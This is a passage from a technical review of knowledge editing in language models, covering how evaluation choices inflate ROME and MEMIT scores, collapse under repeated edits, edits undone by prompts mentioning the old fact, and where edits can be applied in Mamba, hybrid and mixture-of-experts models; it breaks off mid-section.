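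Another cause is that the program truncates each answer to the target's length in tokens. In the experiments, an edited model answered the Nobel question with Röntgen's full name, then kept repeating it. After truncation, this looks like a perfect answer. Truncation can also hide a contradiction. Asked "When does April Fools' Day end at noon?", with the target "April 1st", a model wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

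Yang and colleagues measured these effects with ROME on Llama-3-8b, using 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table starts with the usual scoring, and each row makes one further change:

| Change to the test | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 98.5 |
| Put a task instruction before the question | 93.0 |
| Let the model continue from its own words | 85.1 |
| Replace token matching with a judge | 78.3 |
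| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6 |

The final score is well below the 69.1% in the main comparison, which used a different selection of questions, so the drops are more informative than the exact scores. More than half of the total loss came from letting the model end its own output. Without the task instruction, that change alone lowered the score from 95.4% to 47.8%.

The edit may not cause all of this loss. Mistral-7b, for instance, is a base model that was not trained to answer a question and stop, so it may keep writing after a correct answer even without an edit. The truncated score is therefore useful for testing whether the edit stored the new fact, while the free-writing score is closer to what a user would see. A later paper, *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), also uses free writing to test Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 models, with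 Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge.

### How generalization can be both 98% and 42%

Yoon and colleagues report a generalization score of 98.05% for ROME on Llama-3-8B and CounterFact, using the dataset's usual comparison of two probabilities. Yang and colleagues required the model to predict the right tokens, and their score was 42.2% even when they scored this in the usual way.

Suppose an edit changes Percy Snow's position from linebacker to goaltender. On a paraphrase, the model might give "goaltender" a probability of 3%, "linebacker" 2% and "former" 20%. The edit succeeds under the first rule because 3% is more than 2%, but fails under the second because the model's top prediction is "former".

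Liu, Liu and colleagues scored the same edited models by both rules after 2,000 successive CounterFact edits. For MEMIT on GPT-J, generalization was 89.9% when they compared the two probabilities and 51.3% when the new answer had to be the top prediction. For their own method, GEDIT, on Llama-3, the scores were 93.0% and 68.4%. The difference was 22 to 39 points across all the methods and models that had not collapsed, so the choice of rule could account for roughly half of the 56-point gap between Yoon's result and Yang's.

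The choice of layer probably explains some of the remaining difference. Yoon and colleagues searched for the best layer, while Yang and colleagues ran ROME through EasyEdit, a public library of editing methods, without such a search.

Token matching can also be too strict. On CounterFact paraphrases, Llama-3's score rose from 42.2% to 49.1% when it could write freely, and Mistral's rose slightly. If a correct answer comes after a few extra words, a judge can accept it, but token matching marks it wrong because the expected tokens are in the wrong positions.

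### After a thousand edits

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit edits in a row to each model, keeping every change. ROME's success rate on the edited questions was 0.1% on each of Llama-2, Mistral and Llama-3 when the models wrote freely, and between 3.4% and 11.4% with the usual scoring. At most 2.8% of the models' answers to the test's unrelated questions were still correct.

The success rate for free writing averaged 9.3% across all six methods and three models. One method, a form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5%, and without it the average was just under 3%.

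CounterFact edits lasted somewhat longer on two of the models. After 1,000 edits, ROME's success rate for free writing was 9.4% on Llama-2, 13.1% on Mistral and 2.2% on Llama-3. *ALOE* (2026) reports that ROME and MEMIT also lost almost all efficacy on CounterFact in series of up to 1,301 edits, on both Llama-2-7B and the newer Llama-3.1-8B.

Checking only whether the new object is more probable than the old one can make a collapsed model look half successful. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (Baghel, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of 1,000 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2. The new object was more probable for 56%, 57% and 48% of the edits, respectively, but it was the top prediction for at most 1%. Comparing probabilities is even more misleading for specificity, which was between 76% and 92% although none of the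 neighbouring prompts had the correct answer as the top prediction. Llama-2's perplexity had risen from 31 to about 14,500, so it could no longer predict ordinary text.

These results seem to conflict with those of Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, whose corrected ROME code still worked on GPT-J after 5,000 edits. Yang and colleagues also used the corrected code, so the bug it fixed can't explain the collapse of their gated models.

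Llama-3 appears more fragile under repeated editing than GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested EMMET, a version of ROME that can write several facts at once, by applying 2,000 CounterFact edits one at a time. The new answer was the top prediction for 71.1% of the edits on GPT-2 XL, 98.1% on GPT-J and none on Llama-3. AlphaEdit also failed completely on Llama-3, but reached 97.3% on GPT-2 XL and 99.0% on GPT-J.

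But the failure depends on the facts and the settings. AlphaEdit still had 98.0% efficacy on Llama-3 after 2,000 zsRE edits, and it kept working through 5,000 successive CounterFact edits in Kwon and colleagues' runs on Llama-3.1. GEDIT completely blocks changes along the directions in which ordinary keys vary most and adjusts the remaining protection for each edit. It reached 98.4% efficacy on Llama-3 after the same 2,000 CounterFact edits on which AlphaEdit failed. When Liu, Liu and colleagues added only the first of GEDIT's two changes to AlphaEdit, its efficacy after 10,000 edits rose from zero to 77.8%. Llama-3 can therefore hold thousands of edits to its down-projections, but it needs a different kind of protection than GPT-J does.

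### Leading an edited model back to the old answer

Even a single successful edit may fail when the old answer appears earlier in the prompt. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. They tried three kinds of text before an edit's own prompt:

- **A question containing the old answer.** After an edit that credits Internet Explorer 10 to IBM, the prompt begins "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?"
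- **The old answer repeated.** After an edit that makes Tim Cook an employee of the BBC, the prompt begins with the word "Apple" ten times.
- **A short Wikipedia summary of the old answer.** After an edit that moves a television network from Toronto to London, the prompt begins with a few sentences about Toronto.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ROME had 100% efficacy on all three sets of CounterFact edits without the added text. With the added text, the model returned to the old answer in 38.4% of cases after a question, 61.7% after repetition and 55.0% after a Wikipedia summary. The corrected ROME code did no better, at 40.5%, 64.4% and 55.0%. With AlphaEdit, the model returned to the old answer less often after a question (34.5%) but more often after a summary (72.5%).

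These percentages overstate how often an ordinary edit would fail, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from prompts that had already brought back the old answer after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, an editor that uses a trained network to predict weight changes. This selection makes comparisons between models unreliable too, because different prompts may have brought back the old answer in each one. ROME also failed on 49% to 68% of the selected CounterFact prompts for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

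Xie and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing activations with and without the added text. In the early and middle layers, the text weakened the new answer at the subject's last token, but the old answer did not become stronger than the new one there. It did in later layers, where certain attention heads added the old answer to the final token. Removing those heads' contribution made the model less likely to return to the old answer.

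Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads contain the original knowledge, which would mean that changing one MLP leaves part of the old fact in place. However, all three kinds of added text contain or strongly suggest the old answer, so the heads may instead be copying it from the prompt. A useful control would be to add a third answer, neither old nor new, and see whether the model repeats it as readily. Either way, a user who mentions the old fact may well get it back.

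### Architecture, layer or scoring?

Single-edit scores usually depend less on the model than on the scoring method. In *Precise Localization of Memories*, GPT-J and the two Llama models differed by at most 2.5 points on the edit's own prompt. On other facts about the subject, the largest gap was 15.8 points, between GPT-J and Llama-2. By comparison, changing the scoring rule shifted generalization scores by 22 to 39 points, and letting Llama-3 write freely lowered its QAEdit score by 29.6 points.

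Even the 15.8 points can't all be due to architecture, because the models also differ in training data, vocabulary and size. Nobody seems to have edited two models that differ only in whether their MLPs have a gate.

Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B have almost the same architecture, with 32 layers, gated MLPs and keys with 14,336 entries. Yet with the usual scoring on zsRE, ROME reached 99.6% on Llama-3 and only 75.7% on Mistral. That gap is larger than any between GPT-J and a Llama model in the same comparison. Mistral can learn these facts, because fine-tuning reached 100% on them, and ROME reached 96.5% on Mistral with CounterFact. The most likely explanation is that ROME's settings for Mistral, such as the layer or the value search, were poorly suited to zsRE's questions.

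The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of model. *Precise Localization of Memories* also gives results for ROME without its localization step, presumably with a randomly chosen layer. Efficacy fell by only two to three points, while the share of the subject's other facts that survived rose by 11.7 points on GPT-J and 13.8 on both Llama models. However, the edited models also wrote more repetitive text.

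Layer choice might also explain ROME's weak generalization on Qwen3. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) found that edits in GPT-J's higher layers generalized less well to paraphrases, and that the subject's key changed more with the wording of the prompt in those layers. For their own method, Chen and colleagues edited layers 18 to 20 in both Qwen3 models but layers 6 to 8 in GPT-J. They took ROME's settings from earlier work, and if those also placed the Qwen3 edits high in the network, depth could account for much of the gap. Editing each layer of Qwen3-8B in turn, with the same paraphrases and scoring, would show whether it does.

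## Can Mamba be edited although it has no feed-forward block?

ROME can edit Mamba even though it has no feed-forward block. Each Mamba layer ends in a matrix that writes to the residual stream, and ROME can store a new fact in that matrix. The evidence comes from one study, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, in which Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau edited Mamba-2.8b. Many newer recurrent models also contain ordinary MLPs, so an editing method can change the same matrix in them as in Llama.

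### Inside a Mamba block

A Mamba block replaces both the attention and the MLP of a transformer layer, and adds to the residual stream only once. Mamba-2.8b has 64 of these blocks stacked in sequence.

Let $x_i$ be the normalized residual-stream vector of token $i$, with 2,560 entries. The block processes it in five steps:

1. The matrix $W_a$ widens $x_i$ to 5,120 entries.
2. A convolution mixes each of these entries with the same entry for the three tokens before it. SiLU, the nonlinear function in Llama's gate, turns the result into $c_i$.
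3. A state-space step adds $c_i$ to a running memory of the text so far and reads out a vector $s_i$.
4. On a separate path, the matrix $W_g$ also widens $x_i$ to 5,120 entries, and SiLU turns the result into the gate $g_i$. This path uses no other token.
5. The block multiplies $s_i$ and $g_i$ entry by entry. The matrix $W_o$ brings the product back to 2,560 entries, and the block adds it to the residual stream.

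In one line, the update is

$$h_i \;\leftarrow\; h_i + W_o\,(s_i\odot g_i), \qquad g_i=\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g\,x_i)$$

The state-space step handles each entry of $c_i$ separately. For one entry, it computes

$$z_i = A_i\,z_{i-1} + b_i\,c_i, \qquad s_i = r_i^{T}z_i$$

The memory $z_i$ is a short, fixed-length list of numbers. $A_i$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, $b_i$ sets how $c_i$ enters the memory, and $r_i$ sets how the block reads it. Mamba computes all three from the current input, so a token can erase nearly all of the memory or almost none of it.

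The block closely resembles the gated MLP in Llama:

| | Llama's MLP | Mamba block |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}\,x)$ | $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g\,x)$ |
| What the gate multiplies | $W_{up}\,x$ | $W_a\,x$ after the convolution, SiLU and state-space step |
| Matrix that writes to the residual stream | $W_{down}$ | $W_o$ |
| Entries in the key, relative to the residual stream | 2.7 to 3.5 times as many | twice as many |

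The key for $W_o$, like the key for $W_{down}$, is the product that enters the matrix, and ROME's formula applies to it unchanged. But for $W_o$, one factor of the product contains information from earlier tokens.

A Llama key also depends on earlier tokens, but only through $x$, to which attention has already added context. Two tokens with the same $x$ therefore always have the same key in Llama, but they can have different keys in Mamba. In the first block, for example, $x$ for "Jordan" depends on that word alone, so it is the same in "Michael Jordan" and "Neil Jordan". Suppose that, for one entry of the key, the memory halves at each token, "Michael" contributes 2, "Neil" contributes nothing and "Jordan" contributes 1. In "Michael Jordan", $s$ at "Jordan" is then $1 + 0.5\times2 = 2$, and with a gate of 1.5 the key's entry is 3. In "Neil Jordan", $s$ is 1 and the entry is 1.5.

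The key is still a single well-defined vector for a given text, because later tokens can't change it. But ROME's random prefixes now affect it directly through the memory, as well as through $x$. A program must therefore run whole passages through the model when it records keys, both for the edited fact and for the key covariance. Feeding in tokens one at a time without the memory would produce keys that never occur in real text.

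The key has 5,120 entries, so the covariance for one block takes about 105 MB, less than for GPT-2 XL. Covariances for all 64 blocks would take 6.7 GB.

### Where Mamba recalls a fact

Sen Sharma and colleagues traced 400 facts in Mamba-2.8b and in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size with ordinary two-matrix MLPs. The facts cover six relations, including athletes' sports, companies' headquarters and countries' capitals.

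They changed the way causal tracing spoils the subject. Instead of adding noise, they swapped in another subject with a different answer. For example, they replaced "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "Pelé professionally played", which changes the prediction from basketball to soccer. They then restored single activations from the Jordan run and measured how much of the lost probability of "basketball" came back:

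$$\text{indirect effect} = \frac{p_{restored} - p_{swapped}}{p_{original} - p_{swapped}}$$

A value of 1 means full recovery. Noise can push a model into states that no real text produces, and swapping subjects avoids this. But any activation that distinguishes Jordan from Pelé can score well, even if it contains only the person's identity and not the sport.

As in GPT, restoring the residual stream had strong effects at the subject's last token in early and middle layers and at the prompt's last token in later layers.

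The researchers next restored each component's output in ten neighbouring layers at a time. These are the results in words:

| Output restored | Subject's last token, early and middle layers | Prompt's last token, later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba's whole block | strong | strong |
| Mamba's state-space step, $s$ | weak | strong |
| Mamba's gate, $g$ | weak | weaker still |
| Pythia's MLP | strong | weak |

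Mamba's state-space step behaves much like attention in GPT, but Mamba has no counterpart to Pythia's MLPs, which have a strong effect at the subject and little effect at the end of the prompt. Mamba's gate also has more effect at the subject than at the end, but its effects are very small.

To see which path recall depends on, Sen Sharma and colleagues restored a residual-stream vector and then blocked one component at that token by keeping it in its swapped state in every layer. Meng and colleagues had used the same test on MLPs and attention. At the subject's last token, blocking the state-space step, the gate or the whole block's output greatly reduced the benefit of restoring a vector below about layer 27. (Mamba's layer numbers here count from 1, as in the paper.) Blocking the whole output had the largest effect, followed by the gate and then the state-space step. At the prompt's last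 token, blocking the state-space step or the whole output had the most effect in layers 47 to 50.

In Mamba, the gate and the state-space step both contribute to early recall. The split between early and late layers is sharper than in Pythia, but the split between components is less clear.

This test can't support the researchers' further conclusion that $W_o$ plays a larger role than the other two, because blocking the output of $W_o$ also blocks everything that the gate and the state-space step contribute. The paper also subtracts the separate effects of $s$ and $g$ from the effect of the whole output and attributes the remainder to $W_o$, but a remainder is expected whenever two factors are multiplied. If both factors are 1 in the original run and 0 in the swapped one, restoring either factor alone leaves the product at 0, while restoring the product itself brings back 1. The remainder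 is therefore 1, although $W_o$ is the same matrix in every run.

### Edits to the three matrices

Each of the three matrices is linear, so Sen Sharma and colleagues could apply ROME to all of them. They edited the first 2,000 CounterFact records, one matrix and one layer at a time, and scored the edits with CounterFact's usual comparison of two probabilities.

The key is the gated product for $W_o$ and the block's input, $x$, for $W_a$ and $W_g$. The value search adjusts the output of the chosen matrix until the model gives the new answer. The search also runs the rest of the block, so it needs no formula for inverting SiLU or the state-space step.

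The paper presents the scores as curves over the layers, with no table of figures. All three matrices gave high overall scores in a range of early and middle layers, but each had its own pattern:

- **$W_o$** gave the best overall score. It generalized better than the other two, with competitive specificity.
- **$W_g$** worked in many layers, including early ones, but efficacy and generalization dropped suddenly in some middle layers. The study's project page calls it unpredictable after layer 30.
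- **$W_a$** generalized poorly in early layers.

Generalization and the overall score fell after about layer 43 for both $W_g$ and $W_o$.

The weakness of $W_a$ can't be due to its key, because $W_g$ has the same input and generalized well in the same early layers. A more likely cause is that a change to the output of $W_a$ enters the convolution and the memory, so it reaches later tokens within the same block. The value search may come to rely on this route, which depends on the words between the subject and the answer, and a paraphrase changes those words. A change to $W_g$ or $W_o$ affects only the current token until the next block. This explanation fits the results, but the study did not test it.

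The sudden failures of $W_g$ also have no tested explanation. They may occur because the gate can only rescale the state-space step's output, $s$. If an entry of $s$ is close to zero at the subject's last token, no reasonable gate value will make it large. SiLU also never falls below −0.28, so the gate can hardly reverse an entry's sign. These limits don't apply to edits to $W_o$.

Editing $W_o$ worked better than editing $W_g$, although someone choosing a matrix from the traces of single components would probably have picked $W_g$. The gate is the only Mamba component that, like an MLP, has most of its effect at the subject's last token, whereas the output of $W_o$ has strong effects at both the subject and the end of the prompt. The architecture gives another reason to choose $W_g$, because its output does not pass through the state-space step of its own block, just as an MLP's output reaches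 attention only through the residual stream.

The gate's pattern was misleading because ROME only needs a matrix that can change the residual stream by the right amount at the subject's last token. That matrix can also be important at other tokens, as long as the edit doesn't disturb its function there. The key and its covariance are meant to prevent such disturbance. Hase and colleagues had already found that tracing is a poor guide to the best layer to edit in transformers, and in Mamba it is also a poor guide to the best matrix.

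For comparison, the researchers edited the down-projection of Pythia-2.8b in each layer. They found good generalization and specificity over a range of layers in both models. This supports the view that $W_o$ can serve as a down-projection, though only for single edits under a lenient test. They did not make long series of edits or check whether the edited Mamba gives the new fact in free-form answers, so the problems found in Llama under those conditions could well occur in Mamba too.

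### How the fact reaches the end of the prompt

After the model retrieves information about the subject, it has to move that information to the last token. Attention does this in a transformer, and researchers can trace the path by blocking one token from attending to another. Sen Sharma and colleagues could not apply this test to Mamba.

The state-space step itself poses no difficulty. It is linear once the model has computed $A$, $b$ and $r$, so a program can calculate exactly how much of $s_q$, at a later token $q$, comes from $c_k$, at an earlier token $k$, and subtract it:

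$$r_q^{T}\,\Big(\prod_{i=k+1}^{q}A_i\Big)\,b_k\,c_k$$

Information from token $k$ leaks through the convolution. Each $c$ combines four tokens, so $c_{k+1}$, $c_{k+2}$ and $c_{k+3}$ also depend on token $k$. SiLU acts on the combination, which makes it hard to separate out token $k$'s contribution. When the researchers tried to cut off token $k$ by subtracting only its direct contribution, Mamba could often still use it.

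They used a blunter method instead. For one token, they replaced the output of $W_a$ with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, which removes that token's specific information from the memory for all later tokens. They did this in ten neighbouring layers at a time, with 700 facts, and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed:

- Blocking the tokens outside the subject, which state the relation, lowered the probability by up to 50% in early and middle layers.
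- Blocking all the subject's tokens did most harm in the very early layers and again in layers 43 to 48.
- Blocking only the subject's last token did most harm around layers 20 and 21.

The researchers infer that Mamba first joins the parts of a name, identifies the whole subject by about layer 20, and sends information about it to later tokens in layers 43 to 48. That timing would explain why edits to $W_g$ and $W_o$ at the subject lose their effect after about layer 43, when the model is already moving the subject's information to those tokens.

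This method also alters every token between the subject and the end of the prompt, so it doesn't show that information travels directly from the subject to the end. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) went back to cutting single connections, by setting the direct contribution from one token to another to zero in nine neighbouring layers. It tested Mamba, its successor Mamba-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba on 672 CounterFact prompts that all the models completed correctly.

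Cutting the last token off from the subject in the layers somewhat above the middle clearly lowered the probability of the right answer in every model. GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral showed the same pattern. Endy and colleagues did not stop information leaking through the convolution, so the dependence on the subject may be stronger than they measured.

GPT-2 depends on the relation's tokens in very early layers, while the Mamba models depend on them mainly in later ones. Unlike the Mamba models, GPT-2 also depends heavily on the first token of the prompt. Mamba may therefore avoid the collapses that edits to one-word subjects caused in GPT-2 XL, where first tokens all have nearly the same key, but nobody seems to have measured how much first-token keys vary in Mamba.

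When the researchers blocked the last token's contribution to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, the probability of the correct answer jumped to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They could not explain this. Such a jump probably means that the blocking put the models in a state far from normal use, which is a reason for caution about the whole method.

Endy and colleagues also divided the memory's entries by how quickly they fade. Blocking the slowest-fading third between the subject and the last token did nearly as much harm as blocking all entries, while blocking the fastest-fading third did almost none. Later blocks presumably use the same slow-fading entries to carry an edited fact to the end of the prompt.

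The later layers of Mamba and Pythia also extract facts from the subject's vector in similar ways. Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced those layers with one linear function per relation, estimated from five examples. The function gave the same answer as the model for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. It did poorly in both models for relations with many possible answers.

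### Does left-to-right prediction put recall at the end of the subject?

Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that Mamba and transformers recall facts in the same place because both learn to predict text from left to right. Such a model can't identify "Michael Jordan" until it reaches "Jordan", and having facts about him ready is useful from that point on. The researchers expect future left-to-right architectures to behave the same way.

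One way to test this is with models that do not read from left to right. Masked diffusion models learn to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, and generate an answer by filling in a row of blanks over several steps. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced two of them, LLaDA and Dream, along with left-to-right models of the same depth and similar size. In both diffusion models, MLPs in early and middle layers had a strong effect at the subject's last token, just as in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

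The editing results matched the traces. Park and Jo used MEMIT to write 500 CounterFact facts at once, placing the edit at different tokens. In both diffusion models, editing worked best at the subject's last token, fairly well at its first, and much less well at tokens after the subject.

Dream is weak evidence here, because its developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, so its results show that a model can recall facts at the end of the subject without having learned to predict from left to right.

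Reading order may still make recall more concentrated. The peaks in the diffusion models were lower and more spread out, even when Park and Jo compared facts that both kinds of model predicted with similar confidence.

Order also affects what the key contains. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* describes how LLaDA's first attention layer adds the wording of the relation to the subject's vector, and MLPs in layers 1 to 8 use the result to look up the fact. When the researchers let subject tokens attend only to the relation in that first attention layer, it kept 84% of its effect. When they hid the subject and showed the object instead, the lookup moved to the object's position.

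In a left-to-right model, the key at the subject can't include the relation when the relation comes later in the prompt. At "Jordan", the model hasn't yet processed the words that specify his sport or his birthplace, so the same key has to work for both. This suggests a narrower version of the conjecture, that reading order explains why the key lacks the relation but isn't needed to explain why recall happens at the subject.

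The conjecture also doesn't predict which component recalls the fact. At the subject's last token, Choe and colleagues found strong effects from early MLPs in Llama and from early attention in Qwen, although both models predict from left to right. In Mamba, the gate and the state-space step both contribute to recall. For a new left-to-right architecture, the subject's last token is a good place to start, but choosing the matrix and layer requires trial edits.

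### Mamba-2, RWKV and Gated DeltaNet

No one seems to have published a rank-one edit of the recurrent part of any newer model. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tested three other transformer methods on Mamba and RWKV, including steering a model by adding a vector to its residual stream, but did not test weight editing. Endy and colleagues suggest that their cuts could show where to edit Mamba-2, but did not make any such edits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of interpretability research, still listed how recurrent models store and update information among the questions that transformer studies had not addressed.

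The formulas nevertheless show where ROME could apply.

Mamba-2 adds a normalization just before the output matrix, according to *Transformers to SSMs* (2024). The key is then the normalized vector. This causes less trouble than the normalization in Gemma and OLMo 2, which follows the edited matrix and distorts its output, because Mamba-2's output matrix still writes directly to the residual stream. Like the normalization in those models, Mamba-2's normalization could also keep an edit at full strength when a new context shortens the gated product.

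Gated DeltaNet is the recurrent layer in recent Qwen models. Its memory stores associations between tokens, with one gate for retaining old content and another for writing new content. *DeltaTrace* (2026) explains that after reading from the memory, the layer applies a normalization, an output gate and a linear projection. This projection corresponds to Mamba's $W_o$, and its input would be the key.

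**RWKV**, a family of recurrent models, alternates time-mixing blocks, which carry information between tokens, with channel-mixing blocks, which resemble MLPs. In the version that *RWKV* (2023) describes, the channel-mixing block multiplies the output of its last matrix by a gate between 0 and 1 before adding it to the residual stream. An editing method would have to search for the value before this gate, and could change little in entries where the gate is near 0. The time-mixing block applies its gate before its output matrix, so that matrix may be easier to edit. The paper also traces how information moves through a model with 430 million parameters, but does not try to change a fact.

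All of these matrices meet the algebraic requirements for a rank-one edit, but so did $W_g$ in Mamba, and edits to it failed in some layers. Anyone editing a newer model would need to repeat the sweep over matrices and layers.

### Hybrids keep an ordinary down-projection

Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with a smaller number of attention layers. Most of them also have a separate MLP or expert layer after each recurrent or attention part. The hybrid in *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), for example, repeats a sequence of a recurrent part, an MLP, attention over a limited window of text, and another MLP. An editor can leave the recurrent part alone and change the MLP's down-projection, as in Llama. The key is again the input to that matrix, and information from earlier tokens reaches it only through the residual stream.

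Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. The qwen3_5 module in TransformerLens, a software library for studying models' internals, lists the model's MLPs as dense and gated. IBM's Granite-4.0-H uses Mamba-2 for 36 of its 40 layers and attention for the other four.

Even if a model has a matrix like the one edited in GPT, the best layer to edit may be in a different place. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied how Qwen3.5 and Granite look up information in the prompt. They gave the models a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the word that goes with "mango". In Qwen3.5-9B, the recurrent layers just before one attention layer prepared the request, and that attention layer found the answer. When the researchers replaced the output of those recurrent layers with their output from a prompt about a different word, the model gave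 that word's answer in 97% to 99% of cases.

If hybrids fetch facts from the subject in the same way, an edit must come before the attention layer that fetches them. But Zeng and colleagues studied information given in the prompt, not facts stored in the weights, and their results suggest that the ability to use each develops differently with depth. They removed the upper layers of Qwen3.5-9B one by one and tested the model after each removal. With 24 of its 32 layers, the model kept 94% of its ability to look up the pairs, after allowing for chance, but only 47% of its performance on six tests of knowledge and common sense. Retrieval from the prompt appeared abruptly at layer 19, counting from 0, while performance on the knowledge tests rose gradually. The position of the attention layer that reads the list therefore doesn't reliably show where to edit a stored fact, and trial edits remain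 the safer way to choose.

At least one hybrid, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has already received edits of this family, in Maksimov and colleagues' tests of a least-squares editor for mixture-of-experts models. Its model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-MTP-GGUF*, lists 40 layers in ten groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. A user gives the same layout in *Architectural Comparison*, a post on the model's official page, and notes that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B shares it.

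Those tests don't cover editing a recurrent layer's own matrices, because the method changes the feed-forward networks. They do require choosing which networks within a layer to edit, a choice that doesn't arise with Llama. Each of the 40 layers in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 small networks, called experts, in place of a single MLP. For each token, the layer uses eight of these and one more that all tokens share. *MoEEdit* (2026) formulates editing in such models as updating the experts' own projection matrices, so an edit has to reach the experts that the subject's last token uses.

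## In a mixture-of-experts model, which expert holds a fact?

Probably no single expert holds a fact. In the experiments published so far, a fact depends on many experts, each of which contributes to many facts. Nobody seems to have traced facts to individual experts at the subject's last token, which is where ROME makes its edit.

### The router and its experts

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, a router sends each token to a few of the layer's many experts. This gives the model more parameters without a matching increase in computation per token. Maksimov and colleagues name GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 among the leading models that use the design.

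The router is a matrix $P$ with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the token's normalized vector $x$ gives each expert a score, $s = Px$. The layer runs only the $K$ experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs with weights:

$$y=\sum_{e\in S} g_e\,E_e(x),\qquad g_e=\frac{\exp(s_e)}{\sum_{j\in S}\exp(s_j)}$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen experts, $E_e(x)$ is the output of expert $e$ and $g_e$ is its weight. The denominator includes only the chosen experts, so their weights add up to 1. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $K$ is 2. The first two experts get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two do not run. Some models include all the experts in the denominator, so the chosen experts' weights add up to less than 1.

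Some models also have shared experts, and the layer adds their output to the sum for every token. These are the counts for four models:

| Model | MoE layers | Routed experts per layer | Active per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | none |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 | 4 | none |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 40 | 256 | 8 | 1 |

Expert size also varies between models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) reports that one expert has 768 hidden units in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 14,336 in Mixtral, as many as the whole MLP of Llama-3-8B.

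Each expert is normally a gated MLP with its own down-projection, so each active expert has its own key. At the subject's last token, a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B therefore has eight keys and eight matrices that ROME could edit, while a Llama layer has one of each.

### Restoring a layer, then single experts

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to trace facts to experts. It studies Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and Mixtral-8x7B with 256 CounterFact facts per model, using half to choose a layer and an expert and the other half to validate the choice.

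As in ordinary causal tracing, they added noise to the subject's tokens and restored parts of the clean run. They measured success by the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. For the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", for example, they subtracted the logit of a false answer, "Milan", from the logit of "Virginia". The rescue is how much restoring a part raises this difference.

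They first restored the output of one whole MoE layer at a time at the prompt's final token. Layer 44 gave the largest rescue in Qwen3 and layer 19 in Mixtral. For each expert in that layer, they then calculated the difference between its contributions in the clean and noisy runs, and added this difference to the noisy run. They picked the expert with the largest average rescue, considering only experts that were active for at least half of the facts in the first set so that they wouldn't choose one that happened to help with one or two facts.

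These are the average rescues on the 128 validation facts:

| What was restored | Qwen3, layer 44 | Mixtral, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer's output | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| The chosen expert | 0.463 (expert 69) | 0.099 (expert 6) |
| Another active expert, on average | 0.063 | 0.274 |

In Qwen3, the noise lowered the logit difference by about 5.7 on average. Restoring layer 44 recovered only about 16% of that loss. Expert 69 alone accounted for 51.4% of the layer's recovery, or about 8% of the loss. The right answer became more probable in 67.2% of cases but never became the model's top prediction.

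Expert 69 seems to contribute something specific to each fact. When Lu and colleagues inserted its contribution from a different fact, the average rescue was −0.032. Expert 69 also rescued 0.459 more than the active expert whose routing weight was closest to its own. Part of that advantage came from the size of its output, because the gap shrank to 0.188 when both contributions had the same length. Even then, expert 69 rescued nearly five times as much as the other expert. The researchers arrived at expert 69 in all 25 combinations of data split and activity threshold that they tried.

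But expert 69 was the most useful expert in its layer for only 53 of the 115 validation facts where Lu and colleagues could rank the active experts.

In Mixtral, expert 6 did worse than the other experts, partly because the router did not select it for 45 of the 128 facts. On the other 83, it trailed the other active expert by only 0.081. Restoring both experts selected in the clean run rescued 0.461, about as much as restoring the whole layer. This is almost guaranteed because the layer's output is the sum of their contributions.

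A better test compares the pair of experts from the clean run with other pairs. That pair rescued 0.303 more than random pairs of Mixtral's eight experts, but random pairs can include experts that were inactive in both runs and so have nothing to contribute. A fairer comparison, possible for 70 facts, used only pairs of experts that were active in at least one of the runs. The pair from the clean run still rescued 0.176 more than the average alternative. In Mixtral, the evidence therefore points to the pair rather than to either expert alone.

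Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's many small experts may develop narrower roles than Mixtral's eight large ones. Training history may matter too. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick note in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) that Mixtral's experts show little specialization, probably because its developers started from a trained dense model and copied its MLP into every expert. The experiment cannot separate these causes because it covers only two models, which differ in many ways.

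### What expert 69 seems to do

Expert 69 helped much more with some kinds of fact than with others:

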